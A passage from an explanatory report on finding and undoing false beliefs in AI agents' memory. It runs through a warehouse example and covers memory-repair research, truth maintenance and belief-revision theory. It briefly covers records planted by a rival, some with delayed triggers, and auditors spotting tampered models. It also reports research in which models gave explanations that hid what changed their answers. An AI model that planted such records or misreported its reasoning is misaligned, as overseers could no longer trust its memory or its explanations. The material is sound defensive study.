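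Finding an edit is also different from finding an error. If an engineer uses ROME to correct "2 days" to "9 days", the correction leaves the same kind of trace as an edit that introduced the mistake. A model can also acquire a false belief through ordinary training, without a targeted edit. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies facts that researchers implanted by training on synthetic documents. Probes, which are classifiers that read the model's internal signals, did not distinguish some of these facts from genuine knowledge. The paper also warns that when a probe does detect an implanted fact, this doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be responding to a quirk of the training documents.

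The newest approach is to have a strong language model inspect the weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, GPT-6 Astra read pairs of adapters, which are small sets of weights that modify a larger model, and picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 pairs. Random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. However, no model could describe the malicious behaviour, and Qwen3.8-27B did no better than chance. In *Lazare, veni foras*, the auditors could also run the models they inspected. Astra flagged 73% of the 114 tampered models and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%, but Astra gave no verdict on nearly all of the 103 clean ones. Both papers are preprints from November 2026, and neither tests whether an auditor can find a single false fact.

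### Waiting for a prediction to fail

The agent's ordinary work tests many of its beliefs at no extra cost. If it expects goods from Supplier A within 2 days and they haven't come by the third, either the note is wrong or this delivery is late. Suppose the agent gives the note a 90% chance of being right, and a supplier that normally takes 2 days is late 5% of the time. If a wrong note always leads to a late delivery, the chance that the note is right after one late delivery is

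(0.9 × 0.05)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) = 31%

After a second late delivery, it is 2%. The arrival date also gives the agent the correct figure, which probing the weights or searching for contradictions might not.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* that agents often waste this evidence. They studied agents doing household tasks in simulated homes, and attributed 31 of the 100 failed attempts they inspected mainly to the agent not recording what an action had revealed. An agent that finds a drawer locked, for example, may later try it again. Of 400 failures sampled from their own benchmark, 61.3% began when the agent acted on a memory that its own history contradicted. The warehouse agent should therefore record the expected date with every order and compare it with the actual date. Otherwise it may blame traffic for each late delivery.

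Some false beliefs prevent the test that would expose them. If a rival plants a note that Supplier B's goods arrive damaged, the agent stops ordering from Supplier B, so it never sees an undamaged delivery. A planted record that takes effect only after a trigger causes no failures until then. By the time a prediction fails, the harm has often already happened, as with the loss of about 70 sales in the Supplier A example.

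### Checking the premises of a plan

The agent can find the error before that loss by observing the world again, for example by checking the goods-received log or timing a small trial order. Such a check also catches outdated facts, and it can expose errors that an agent can't detect by reasoning after a reset. But checks can be expensive, and the agent can't always observe what it needs to. Nobody can observe a past phone call again, and a new call to Supplier A establishes only what the supplier promises, which may differ from what it does.

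Agents don't reliably check their stored information at the right time. Peng, Feng and colleagues (*StateWise*, preprint, October 2026) examined 100 sessions between coding agents and real users. They found 40 likely cases of an agent relying on stored information after evidence had appeared that it no longer applied. When an agent proposes an action with outside effects, their system, also called StateWise, checks the stored records behind that action.

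StateWise first works out which records affect the agent's plan. It removes or changes one record, has the agent plan again, and compares the two plans. In the warehouse, changing the delivery time would change the reorder level, but changing Supplier A's postcode would not, so there would be no reason to check the postcode before ordering.

StateWise then examines the source, age and scope of each important record. If this doesn't settle whether the record is valid, it inspects the environment with read-only tools, or asks the developer if the question is about human intention. It writes any correction to the store, keeps the old version, and has the agent plan again. Finally, it checks the new plan against the corrected records and the safety rules. If an important record remains uncertain, the agent stops.

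In the paper's main example, an agent remembers that a branch of a code repository is unprotected and prepares to overwrite it. StateWise checks the repository, finds that the branch is now protected and corrects the record. The agent then submits its changes for review instead.

The researchers tested the system on 150 coding cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent's model. In 125 cases the agent had to carry out an operation, and in the other 25 the right response was to stop. They changed only one record in each case.

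| The record in question | Correct and safe overall | Required operations completed | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, with StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

Removing the false record prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored little of the agent's ability to do its job. It completed 34 of the 125 operations with the false record, 44 with no record and 96 with the correct one. Deleting the false record didn't supply the fact the agent needed. If somebody deletes "Supplier A delivers in 2 days", the warehouse agent has no delivery time to multiply by its daily demand, so it must guess the reorder level or stop ordering until it learns the real delivery time.

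Telling the agent to inspect its workspace and refresh its information helped much less than StateWise did. In a comparison on 150 cases, StateWise got 88.7% right, while the agent with that instruction got 42.0% right. The agent inspected its workspace in only 105 of the cases, and it chose what to inspect. StateWise's corrections also lasted. In 32 sequences of four tasks, with the conversation cleared after each task, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks when StateWise had a chance to repair the record during the first, compared with 1.0% when the false record was left in place.

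The 93.3% can't all come from repairing the record, since the agent scored only 80.7% when the record was correct from the start. StateWise's other checks and its questions to the developer probably prevented unrelated mistakes. The conditions were also favourable, because each case had a single defective record, the developer's answers were simulated, and software could inspect most of the relevant facts. Someone also has to specify in advance which kinds of record are relevant to which actions, and how to verify them. A store in which several false records support one another would be a harder test.

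### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 records are false, and a detector catches 90% of false records but also flags 5% of true ones. It flags 90 of the 100 false records and 495 of the 9,900 true ones. Of its 585 flags, only 90 are right, or about 15%. In general, if π is the share of false records, t the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

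πt/(πt + (1 − π)f)

Deleting all 585 flagged records would remove 90 errors but also 495 sound records, and the StateWise results suggest that losing sound records can do serious harm. It is better to check each flagged record. That would find the 90 errors, compared with about 6 in a random sample of 585 records.

A second detector with the same error rates can shorten the list further. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it also flags 81 of the 90 false records and about 25 of the 495 true ones, so roughly three in four of the remaining flags are right. But keeping only the records that both detectors flag misses 19 of the 100 false ones. If the second detector makes the same mistakes as the first, it adds nothing.

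Choosing which records to check can matter as much as choosing the detector. Suppose 20% of the 1,000 records from unfamiliar web pages are false. The original detector flags 180 of the 200 false records and 40 of the 800 true ones, so 82% of its flags are correct.

### Spending a limited number of checks

An agent that can't check everything should start where a check saves the most. Let p be the probability that a record is wrong, n the number of times the agent would use it before the error came to light anyway, L the loss per use, and c the cost of a check. If a check reliably finds and corrects the error, the expected saving per euro is

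pnL/c

A check is worthwhile when this exceeds 1. The table applies the formula to four of the warehouse's records. The losses in the first two rows are based on 9 euros per lost sale, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Record | p | n | L | c | Saving per euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily demand is 10 units | 20% | 1 | €405 | €1 | 81 |
| Supplier A delivers in 2 days | 10% | 1 | €630 | €5 | 12.6 |
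| Supplier B's goods arrive damaged | 10% | 26 | €40 | €50 | 2.1 |
| Supplier A's postcode | 5% | 1 | €10 | €5 | 0.1 |

The agent checks demand first because reading it from the sales log takes very little effort. It checks the delivery time next because a mistake there is expensive. The note about Supplier B costs little on each order, but it keeps the agent from discovering the mistake, so the loss could continue for a year of fortnightly orders. That justifies a trial order, even though it is the most expensive of the four checks. The agent also checks a record earlier if many rules depend on it, since one check protects them all.

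Early corrections helped most in the append-only stores that Chen and colleagues studied, so a new agent's first notes are also worth checking before it builds on them.

The formula needs accurate estimates, but an agent that wrongly trusts a note will set p too low, and an attacker might deliberately target records that look unimportant. It is therefore sensible to spend part of the budget on checking records chosen at random. If 3 of 300 random checks find an error, probably between 0.2% and 3% of the records in the store are false. If a detector catches 90% of false records and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, the share of its flags that are correct could then be from about 4% to 36%.

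## Recording what each belief rests on

When a check shows that Supplier A doesn't deliver in 2 days, the agent must also find which of its other beliefs came from that figure. Searching the store for "2 days" won't turn up the rule "reorder when stock falls to 20 units", because the rule doesn't mention a delivery time. The agent can find the rule only if something recorded the link when the agent derived the rule. In the 1970s, computer scientists were already writing programs to keep such records, and philosophers have since worked out a theory of how a rational agent should change its beliefs.

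### Beliefs as nodes, reasons as links

In 1979, Jon Doyle described the truth maintenance system, the best-known program of this kind. It works alongside a problem solver, the program that does the reasoning. The problem solver passes on each conclusion it draws, along with the grounds for it. The truth maintenance system stores each belief as a node and each inference as a justification, which is a link from the grounds to the conclusion. A belief can have several justifications. A node is "in" while the system has adequate support for it and "out" otherwise. A belief that is out isn't necessarily false, since a belief and its negation can both lack support.

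The warehouse agent's records might look like this:

| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| Supplier A delivers in 2 days | The supplier's email |
| Demand is 10 units a day | The sales log |
| Reorder at 20 units | The delivery time and the demand together |
| One shelf can be rented out | The reorder level |

Suppose somebody retracts the delivery time. In simplified form, the system then does the following:

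1. It marks the delivery time as out, follows the links forward, and marks as out every belief whose current support depended on it.
2. It checks whether any of these beliefs has another justification whose grounds are all still in. If so, it marks that belief as in again.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes, because restoring one belief may restore others.

The reorder level and the shelf plan go out in step 1, but the demand figure stays in because no link leads from the delivery time to it. The search in step 2 yields no other justification for the reorder level, so the agent no longer believes it should reorder at 20 units.

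Suppose a customer contract also sets the reorder level at 20 units. This gives the level a second justification, so step 2 restores it and step 3 restores the shelf plan. The level is still too low for a supplier that takes 9 days, but the agent now holds it for a reason unrelated to the email. This works only if the contract is independent of the agent's own rule. If the person who drafted the contract copied the figure from that rule, and nobody recorded that, the system will keep the rule even though it has lost its only real support.

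The system treats beliefs as symbols and does no arithmetic. It can establish that the 20-unit rule has lost its support, but the problem solver has to work out the new level of 90. Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance". In the warehouse, for example, the system correctly records the email as the source of "Supplier A delivers in 2 days" and keeps that belief labeled "in" as long as nobody questions the email, even if the belief is false.

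A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. The agent might accept the two-day promise only as long as it has no record of a late delivery. When it records that order 4417 took 9 days, the two-day delivery time loses its support without anyone retracting it, and so does the reorder level based on it. Such defaults are convenient, but they can produce loops that never settle, such as when a belief is supported only while the agent doesn't hold it.

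The links also help trace a contradiction back to its causes. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) gives a small puzzle with three yes-or-no choices, each of which requires a slow calculation. Trying all eight combinations separately takes 24 slow calculations. Undoing the most recent choice after each dead end cuts this to 14, but it still repeats calculations and reconsiders choices unrelated to the dead end. Eight of the 14 are avoidable, most of them by consulting the recorded dependencies. In the warehouse, a late delivery contradicts the two-day figure even if the agent has written many other notes since, so the agent has no reason to doubt the newest note first.

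### Beliefs that support only each other

Suppose the agent infers "Supplier A has a local depot" from the two-day delivery time. Weeks later, it cites the depot as a reason to believe the delivery time. Somebody then finds a mistake in the email that gave the delivery time. If the agent only checks whether each belief is supported by something it still believes, both beliefs will pass, because each supports the other.

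Doyle's system therefore requires well-founded support, meaning a chain of reasons that leads back to the system's starting points without passing through the belief itself. The procedure above enforces this by marking the beliefs about the depot and the delivery time as out before it considers restoring either. Each could be restored only if the other were in, so both stay out. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar rule for repairing an agent's memory, so that suspect records can't be used to support one another.

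The same rule would stop some of the self-reinforcement described earlier. The justifications for the note, the plan and the summary would all lead back to the misread email, so the AI would stop relying on all three when it stopped relying on that email.

### Labelling each belief with its assumptions

A system like Doyle's maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To compare "2 days" with "9 days", an agent has to adopt one figure and work out its consequences, then switch to the other and do the same. De Kleer's assumption-based system avoids the switching by labelling every belief with the sets of assumptions that would yield it.

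Let E be the assumption that the email is right, G that the goods-received log is right, S that the sales log is right, and C that the contract applies. The labels are then:

| Belief | Sets of assumptions that yield it |
|---|---|
| Supplier A delivers in 2 days | {E} |
| Supplier A delivers in 9 days | {G} |
| Demand is 10 units a day | {S} |
| Reorder at 20 units | {E, S} or {C} |
| Reorder at 90 units | {G, S} |

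To label a conclusion, the system takes one set from the label of each of the conclusion's grounds and merges them, repeating this for every combination. It drops any set that contains another set on the list, since the extra assumptions aren't needed. It also drops nogoods, de Kleer's term for sets that lead to a contradiction. Delivery can't take both 2 and 9 days, so {E, G} is a nogood. So is {C, G, S}, because it would require two different reorder levels.

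A belief holds under any consistent collection of assumptions that includes one of the sets in its label. If the agent trusts only the two logs, it assumes {G, S} and concludes 90 units, not 20. If it trusts only the email and the sales log, it concludes 20. Both answers stay in the store, so the agent can change its mind about the email without retracting anything. Circular reasons alone can't make a belief hold. If the depot and the delivery time support only each other, neither acquires a set of assumptions, so both labels stay empty.

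The drawback is that a label can hold a very large number of sets, because n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible combinations and a label can contain a large share of them. Suppose a purchasing plan depends on the delivery times of 20 suppliers, and each delivery time has two independent sources. Each set that supports the plan must contain one source for each supplier, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, such sets.

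De Kleer expected such explosions to be rare. He considered his system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because a contradiction among a few assumptions usually rules out a huge number of combinations at once. He argued that a problem would generally force the system through every combination only if it took exponential work to set up or had exponentially many solutions.

Provan (1988) was much less optimistic in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*. He proved that for almost all Boolean expressions (formulas built with "and", "or" and "not"), the number of supporting sets grows exponentially with the number of assumptions. In one of his examples, the system must determine whether an odd number of switches is on. Flipping any switch changes the answer, so every supporting set must include all the switches. With 20 switches, 81 short rules produce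 524,288 sets. A system that tracks only justifications can find one consistent answer to the same problem in time proportional to the number of switches.

The general theorem is weaker evidence against de Kleer than it looks, because Provan's proof relies on almost all Boolean expressions being exponentially long even in their shortest form, and no person or agent would ever write down an expression that long. The switches are weak evidence too, since they have exponentially many solutions, an exception de Kleer allowed for. The purchasing plan is stronger evidence because it involves only 41 inferences and no contradictions. An agent's designer could avoid the problem by storing just the 41 justifications and tracing them when a source comes into doubt. Some questions would take longer to answer, but this is probably the better choice for a store that rarely needs to compare many alternatives.

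### Deciding which belief to give up

When somebody retracts a belief, a truth maintenance system works out which other beliefs must go, but there may be several candidates for that first retraction. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson addressed how to choose among them. Their model, called AGM after their initials, is still at the core of the theory of belief revision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

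The model represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, K, which contains everything that follows logically from anything in it. No real agent could list all these consequences, so it is best to think of K as everything the agent is committed to believing. If Cn stands for the logical consequences of a set of sentences, the model defines three operations:

- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
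- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision adds p and keeps the result consistent. The standard method first removes the opposite of p and then adds p: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The guiding idea, minimal change, is that an agent should give up beliefs only when it has to, and then as few as possible. Suppose the warehouse agent learns that reordering at 20 units is wrong but not why. The figure follows from the delivery time, the demand and the rule for multiplying them, so giving up any one of these is enough to remove it. Under AGM, the agent considers the largest parts of K that don't imply the unwanted belief, selects the best of them, and keeps whatever the selected parts have in common. If it can't decide between doubting the delivery time and doubting the demand, it gives up both.

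Logic alone doesn't determine which parts are best. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, or how useful they are for inquiry and deliberation. The multiplication rule would rank high because it applies to every product. But if an agent measured usefulness by how often it used a record, the delivery time might rank high too. The risk is that the agent would then keep the mistaken delivery time and doubt the sales log instead.

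AGM revision also accepts every new input. An agent that followed it literally would believe any web page it read and discard any beliefs that contradicted the page. Later versions let the agent reject an input. In Makinson's screened revision, for example, the agent protects a core set of beliefs and rejects anything that contradicts them. The checks that Lam and colleagues propose protect an agent's core facts in much the same way.

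### The dispute over recovery

One of AGM's requirements for contraction has been controversial for decades. The recovery postulate requires that an agent that removes a belief and then adds it back should regain everything it believed before:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Giving up a belief and then regaining it often seems to return a person to where she started, as when she believes there is a dollar in her pocket, stops believing it, and then believes it again.

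The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to recovery. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then points out that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source confirms that she had a child. The reader should now believe only that, but recovery would also restore the belief that she had a son and a daughter, which came only from the novel.

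The false details return because the original belief set included consequences the reader had never thought about. "Cleopatra had a son" implies "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son." This conditional doesn't imply that she had a child, so the reader can keep it after giving up the belief that she had one, and minimal change favours keeping it. Once the reader believes again that she had a child, the conditional implies that she had a son. In the warehouse example, a forged brochure might claim that Supplier A has a depot in Hamburg. If the agent rejected the brochure and later learned from the supplier that it had a depot somewhere, recovery would restore the belief that the depot was in Hamburg.

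Nobody has yet found a plausible way to contract belief sets without the recovery postulate. One attempt requires only that every discarded belief contribute in some way to implying the unwanted one, but for belief sets this requirement entails recovery. Severe withdrawal avoids recovery but links unrelated beliefs. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, giving up at least one of the two forces her to give up the other as well.

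### Keeping derived beliefs separate

The problem largely disappears when the agent stores a belief base, which contains only the beliefs it holds in their own right. The agent derives all its other beliefs from the base, and drops a derived belief when it loses its support. The reader's base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter". To stop believing that she had a child, the reader has to remove both. Adding "Cleopatra had a child" afterwards restores no other belief, because the base never contained the troublesome conditional.

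Two agents with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same news if those beliefs rest on different bases. For example, one warehouse agent stores "Supplier A delivers in 2 days" and "reorder at 20 units" as separate notes. A second stores the delivery time and the formula "reorder level = delivery time × 10". Both reorder at 20 units. When they learn that delivery takes 9 days, the first agent still reorders at 20, while the second reorders at 90. An agent that saves a conclusion as an ordinary note turns a derived belief into a basic one, so the conclusion stays the same when the facts behind it change.

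Belief bases also handle contradictions better than belief sets do. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so all inconsistent belief sets are identical. Each contains every sentence in the language, which leaves the agent no way to work out what went wrong. A base with both "2 days" and "9 days" still contains two separate notes, and the agent can drop one. Agents' stores contain conflicting notes often enough for this to matter in practice.

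A base doesn't by itself show which notes led to which conclusions. A program can compute this in formal logic, but an agent's notes are in ordinary language, and the agent may have combined them in ways that no logic describes. A store of notes therefore needs to mark which records were observed and which were derived, and to link each derived record to the ones it came from. The links should also record the transformation that produced each item, which Ding and colleagues count as part of its provenance. If the 20-unit rule is linked to "2 days" and "10 units", the agent can withdraw the rule when either number changes, but to replace the rule it also needs to know that it multiplied them.

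### When a fact held and when the agent stored it

AGM doesn't represent time explicitly, so it doesn't distinguish between learning that a belief was always wrong and learning that the world has changed. Database designers handle this by giving each record two time periods. Valid time is when the fact held in the world, and transaction time is when the database contained the record. A database with both is called bitemporal.

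Suppose the warehouse agent stores the two-day figure on 3 March and finds out on 10 April that delivery has taken 9 days all along. On 20 June it learns that Supplier A opened a new depot on 1 June, which cut the time to 4 days. It never overwrites a figure, and its records look like this:

| Delivery time | Held from | Held until | Stored | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 March | No end known | 3 March | 10 April |
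| 9 days | 1 March | No end known | 10 April | 20 June |
| 9 days | 1 March | 31 May | 20 June | |
| 4 days | 1 June | No end known | 20 June | |

To find the true delivery time on 10 June, the agent looks at the records it hasn't withdrawn and gets 4 days. To find what it believed on 10 June, it looks at the records it had stored by then and not yet withdrawn, and gets 9 days. The order it placed that day with 90 units in stock was early, since it could have waited until stock reached 40, but it was reasonable given what the agent knew. With a single timestamp, the agent might confuse the two answers.

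The two dates also limit how much the agent has to reconsider. The two-day figure was never true, so everything the agent derived from it is suspect. The nine-day figure was true until the end of May, so only conclusions about June and later need rechecking. If the agent had overwritten each figure with the next, it couldn't tell these two kinds of change apart.

The agent's software can record the storage date automatically, but often nobody knows exactly when a fact became true. A web page dated 20 June may describe a depot that opened weeks earlier or one that will open in autumn. A language model that guesses this date may add an error, so it is better to leave the date blank or give a range.

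### Where the records fall short in language models

In Doyle's design, the problem solver can identify exactly which grounds it used. A language model may have 30 notes in its context when it writes a conclusion, and nobody can directly see which ones it used. If the software links the conclusion to all 30, the agent will lose sound conclusions whenever any note turns out to be wrong, but if it links too few, the agent will keep false ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both dangers in their dependency records. The risk of missing a link also grows with the length of the chain. If the software captures each link 90% of the time, it captures all the links in a chain of five inferences only 59% of the time.

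Asking the model for its reasons gives a shorter list, but the list may be wrong. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions arranged so that the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when A was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic reported in 2025 that newer reasoning models also often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. The warehouse agent could write that it chose 20 units because of the sales log when it had copied the figure from an old plan. A record built from that explanation would keep the rule even after somebody withdrew the plan.

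An experiment can provide better evidence. StateWise, for example, removes or changes a record to see whether the agent's plan changes. But removing one record at a time can miss a dependency when two records support the same conclusion. If the email and a web page both give 2 days, deleting either one may leave the plan unchanged, so neither would seem to matter. Testing every pair of 30 notes would take 435 more runs.

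Ordinary code can record exactly what some beliefs rest on. If a small program calculates the reorder level from the delivery record and the demand record, the software can store both inputs and the operation. When the delivery time changes to 9 days, the program can recalculate the level, as a spreadsheet does, without running the model. This works for arithmetic and fixed rules, but not for a judgement such as "Supplier A is unreliable", which the model may have formed from the content and tone of a dozen emails.

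Beliefs in the weights have no recorded justifications, so there is no link to follow from a corrected delivery time to the reorder level. Engineers can log which notes went into each training run to find out which versions of the model were trained on a false note. Methods also exist for estimating how much a training example influenced a given answer, but such an estimate is much weaker than a justification because it doesn't show whether the model would still believe "2 days" for some other reason. An engineer would need to know this before deciding that the belief had lost its support.

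## Undoing damage without losing what was sound

The simplest way to undo a mistake is to restore the whole system from a copy saved before the mistake. Engineers save these copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. Restoring one doesn't require any record of what each belief is based on, but it also removes everything the system has learned since the copy was saved, so most research on repair tries to remove less.

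### Restoring a saved copy

A checkpoint has to cover the store, its search indexes, the harness and the weights, because the system keeps what it learns in all of them. If an engineer restores only the warehouse agent's store, the false note about Supplier A will be gone, but a newer index may still return the text "Supplier A delivers in 2 days". The system prompt may still contain the instruction to reorder at 20 units, and a model that has trained on its notes may still answer "2 days" from its weights. The copies must also come from the same moment. If the engineer copies the index an hour after the store, the index will point to records that the saved store doesn't contain.

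The right checkpoint is the latest one from before the agent wrote the false note, which may be long before anybody noticed a problem. If the software logged when it stored each record, the engineer can look up the date. Otherwise, the engineer can question the saved copies until the answer changes from "9 days" to "2 days". The date of the first bad order is a poor guide, because a planted note can have no effect for months. Gradual degradation is harder to undo, since there may be no last good copy. Each older copy has lost less detail but lacks more of what the agent learned recently, so the engineer has to compromise between the two.

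A model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 54 gigabytes, so a month of daily copies fills about 1.6 terabytes. To save space, an engineer can keep fewer old copies, for example from about 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 days ago. These ten copies reach back almost a year and a half. But if the false note is 33 days old, the newest clean copy is 64 days old, and restoring it also discards 31 days of learning from before the mistake.

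Restoring a copy made just before a mistake is still expensive if the agent discovers the mistake late. Suppose the agent writes 40 records a day, saved the false delivery time 30 days ago, and has since derived 24 other records from it. Restoring that copy removes 1,200 records, including 1,175 unrelated to the mistake. At €2 per record in calls and lookups, relearning those would cost €2,350, and some, such as the note of the phone call with Ana, can't be replaced.

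If the warehouse kept its raw observations, the agent can process the month again without the misleading email. At 10 cents a record, that costs €120, though the agent may misread something else this time. Removing the false note and recalculating only the 24 records derived from it costs €2.40, but the engineer has to find all of them. If the dependency records miss a tenth of the 24, two or three false records stay in use. One bad order based on any of these costs €630 in lost sales, more than five times the cost of reprocessing the month.

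### Repairing only what depended on the mistake

In a preprint from August 2026, Wang and colleagues describe dependency-guided rollback repair, which attempts this narrower kind of repair. It begins after an agent has given a wrong answer and somebody has identified the faulty memory behind it. The repair has five stages:

1. Build a graph. Its nodes are the user's messages, the stored memories and the steps of the agent's work, such as claims, plans, tool calls and answers. The links come from identifiers that the agent's software recorded at the time.
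2. Trace the descendants. The program follows the links forward from the faulty memory or from the step that produced it. A step doesn't count as a descendant merely because it happened later.
3. Keep what has independent support. A claim or plan survives if it also cites at least one memory, claim or tool result that is neither faulty nor a descendant of the fault.
4. Plan the repair. The program deletes the faulty memory, marks unsupported steps as invalid, and selects those that could have affected the final answer. It can also quarantine a derived memory, which keeps the record for audit but stops the agent from using it.
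5. Replay. The agent repeats the selected steps in their original order with the repaired store, then writes a new answer.

One test case shows why the replay is necessary. An agent had to find the cheapest shop for a product, but a corrupted note listed StoreC's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so it recommended StoreB at $66.95. Deleting the note alone would have left the agent without a price for StoreC, so the program also had the agent repeat the price comparison, and the agent then chose StoreC. None of the six alternatives that the team tested corrected the recommendation.

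### Corrected answers that go wrong again

Wang and colleagues built 150 cases about shopping, travel and customer support, each with one to three faulty memories. They gave every method the list of faulty memories and used GPT-4o throughout. To see whether a repair lasted, they loaded the repaired store into a fresh agent and asked the final question again. In the strongest competing method, a language model read the failed run and wrote its own repair plan.

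| Method | Answer corrected | Corrected answers that failed again | Model calls per case | Corrected and still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Repair plan written by a language model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 | 63% |
| Dependency-guided repair, repeating nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 | 78% |

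The last column combines the two percentages before it, and it reverses the ranking of the two main methods. Dependency-guided repair corrected 12 more answers than the other method, but fewer of its cases were still correct when the researchers asked again. Repeating nearly every step made the repairs last much better but took about four times as many model calls. An agent that only has to answer one customer might reasonably use the version with fewer calls, but the warehouse agent needs a lasting repair because it will use its delivery time again for the next order.

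Of the 34 corrected answers that failed again, 25 came from stale memories, where the agent had failed to replace or delete an old fact. Among the other kinds of fault, only 9 of 96 corrected answers failed again. Deleting an outdated fact doesn't add the current one to the store. The agent may have found the current fact in the conversation during the repair but not saved it, so a fresh agent couldn't repeat the answer.

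The team also adapted 50 cases from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark of long agent histories. All the faults were corrupted memories, and 45 of the cases had two to four of them. Dependency-guided repair corrected 68.0% of the answers. The next best method, which traces errors through the agent's log but doesn't change the store, corrected 54.0%. The failure came back in 5.9% of the cases corrected by dependency-guided repair and 3.7% of those corrected by the other method. Since the second method had the lower rate despite leaving every corrupted memory in place, passing the repeat test is weak evidence that a store is clean.

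With newer models, answers corrected through dependency-guided repair no longer failed again more often than those corrected with the model-written plan. Gemini 3.6 Flash corrected its answers in 73.3% of the 150 cases using dependency-guided repair, and 9.1% of those failed again. With the model-written plan, it corrected 74.0%, and 10.8% of those failed again. Qwen3.6-27B did better with dependency-guided repair on both measures. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers created the faults themselves, so the percentages don't predict how often repair would succeed in ordinary use.

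### What the repair can miss

The support check in stage 3 is deliberately lenient. In the 150 cases, it kept 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined, and the program quarantined none. The program repaired the store mostly by deleting the memories that the researchers had already identified and repeating the steps that had produced them.

The warehouse's reorder rule would probably pass this check. "Reorder at 20 units" was derived from the false delivery time and the sound demand figure, and the check requires only one sound source. A truth maintenance system would withdraw the rule, because the rule's justification needs both figures. Even if the rule failed the check, it would stay in use. The program quarantines a derived memory only if it repeats a number, date, identifier or status word that appears in the faulty memory but not in sound ones, and the rule contains "20" while the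 faulty memory contains "2".

A stricter check might be worthwhile even if it leaves more answers uncorrected. When Wang and colleagues removed the check altogether, the share of corrected answers rose to 88.0%, while the share of sound memories that survived fell only from 100% to 98.6%.

The method also relies on a correct diagnosis, because it deletes every memory marked as faulty. An engineer would therefore have to check a detector's flags before passing them to the program. The recorded links also have to be complete.

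### Withdrawing everything first

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption. When someone deletes or corrects a record, or when a tool changes, its system, MemoRepair, immediately withdraws everything derived from the affected record. It then rebuilds what it can from sound material and restores each rebuilt record only after it passes a set of checks. In the warehouse, MemoRepair would withdraw the 20-unit rule at once and later replace it with a 90-unit rule. Until then, the agent would have no rule and would need a safe default.

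Some repairs cost more than they are worth, so the system chooses among them by maximising

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ

Here wᵢ is the value of rebuilding record i, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and xᵢ is 1 if the system rebuilds it and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight given to cost. The system can rebuild a record only if it also rebuilds the withdrawn records on which that record depends.

Suppose λ is 0.3. The reorder rule is worth 2 and takes 10 units of work to rebuild, so it scores 2 − 3 = −1. The shelf plan, which depends on the rule, is worth 5 and takes 5 units, so it scores 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Rebuilding both gives 2.5, but a method that judged records one at a time might skip the rule and then be unable to rebuild the plan. Zhao and colleagues show that a standard network algorithm, minimum cut, always finds the best combination of records to rebuild.

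In tests on records from two benchmarks, ToolBench and MemoryArena, six existing memory systems left 70 to 94% of the affected records in use, while MemoRepair left none. Its design ensures this as long as the dependency records are complete, so the repair rates are more informative. After corrections on ToolBench, MemoRepair restored 45.1% of the records it considered repairable, at 57% of the cost of attempting every possible repair, which restored 48.8%. After deletions on MemoryArena, it restored only 5.1% and left the rest withdrawn, because most of the derived records needed the deleted material.

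Small gaps in the dependency records leave many affected records in use. When the researchers removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected records were missed, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% were. A missing link hides every later record that the system could reach only through it. Both figures are close to what one would expect if each record lay at the end of a single chain of about 19 links, since the whole chain would survive 83% of the time (0.99¹⁹) in the first case and 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹) in the second. The warehouse's chains may be much shorter, but they will grow if the agent keeps deriving rules from earlier rules.

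For the 20-unit rule, withdrawing first is better, because the rule is wrong even though one of its sources is right. When two sources each support a conclusion on their own, as when a brochure and the goods-received log both confirm a delivery time, the lenient check avoids unnecessary work. A system could use both approaches by recording whether a conclusion needs all its sources or any one of them, as truth maintenance systems do. The MemoRepair paper is a preprint, and nobody has independently replicated its results.

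### How databases recover from an attack

Database researchers faced a similar problem decades earlier. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes together. Once the database has committed a transaction, ordinary recovery preserves it even through a power failure, which is a drawback if an attacker made the changes. In 2002, Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu published algorithms for removing malicious transactions without undoing everything that came after them.

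Suppose the warehouse's database commits four transactions:

| Transaction | What it does | Repair |
|---|---|---|
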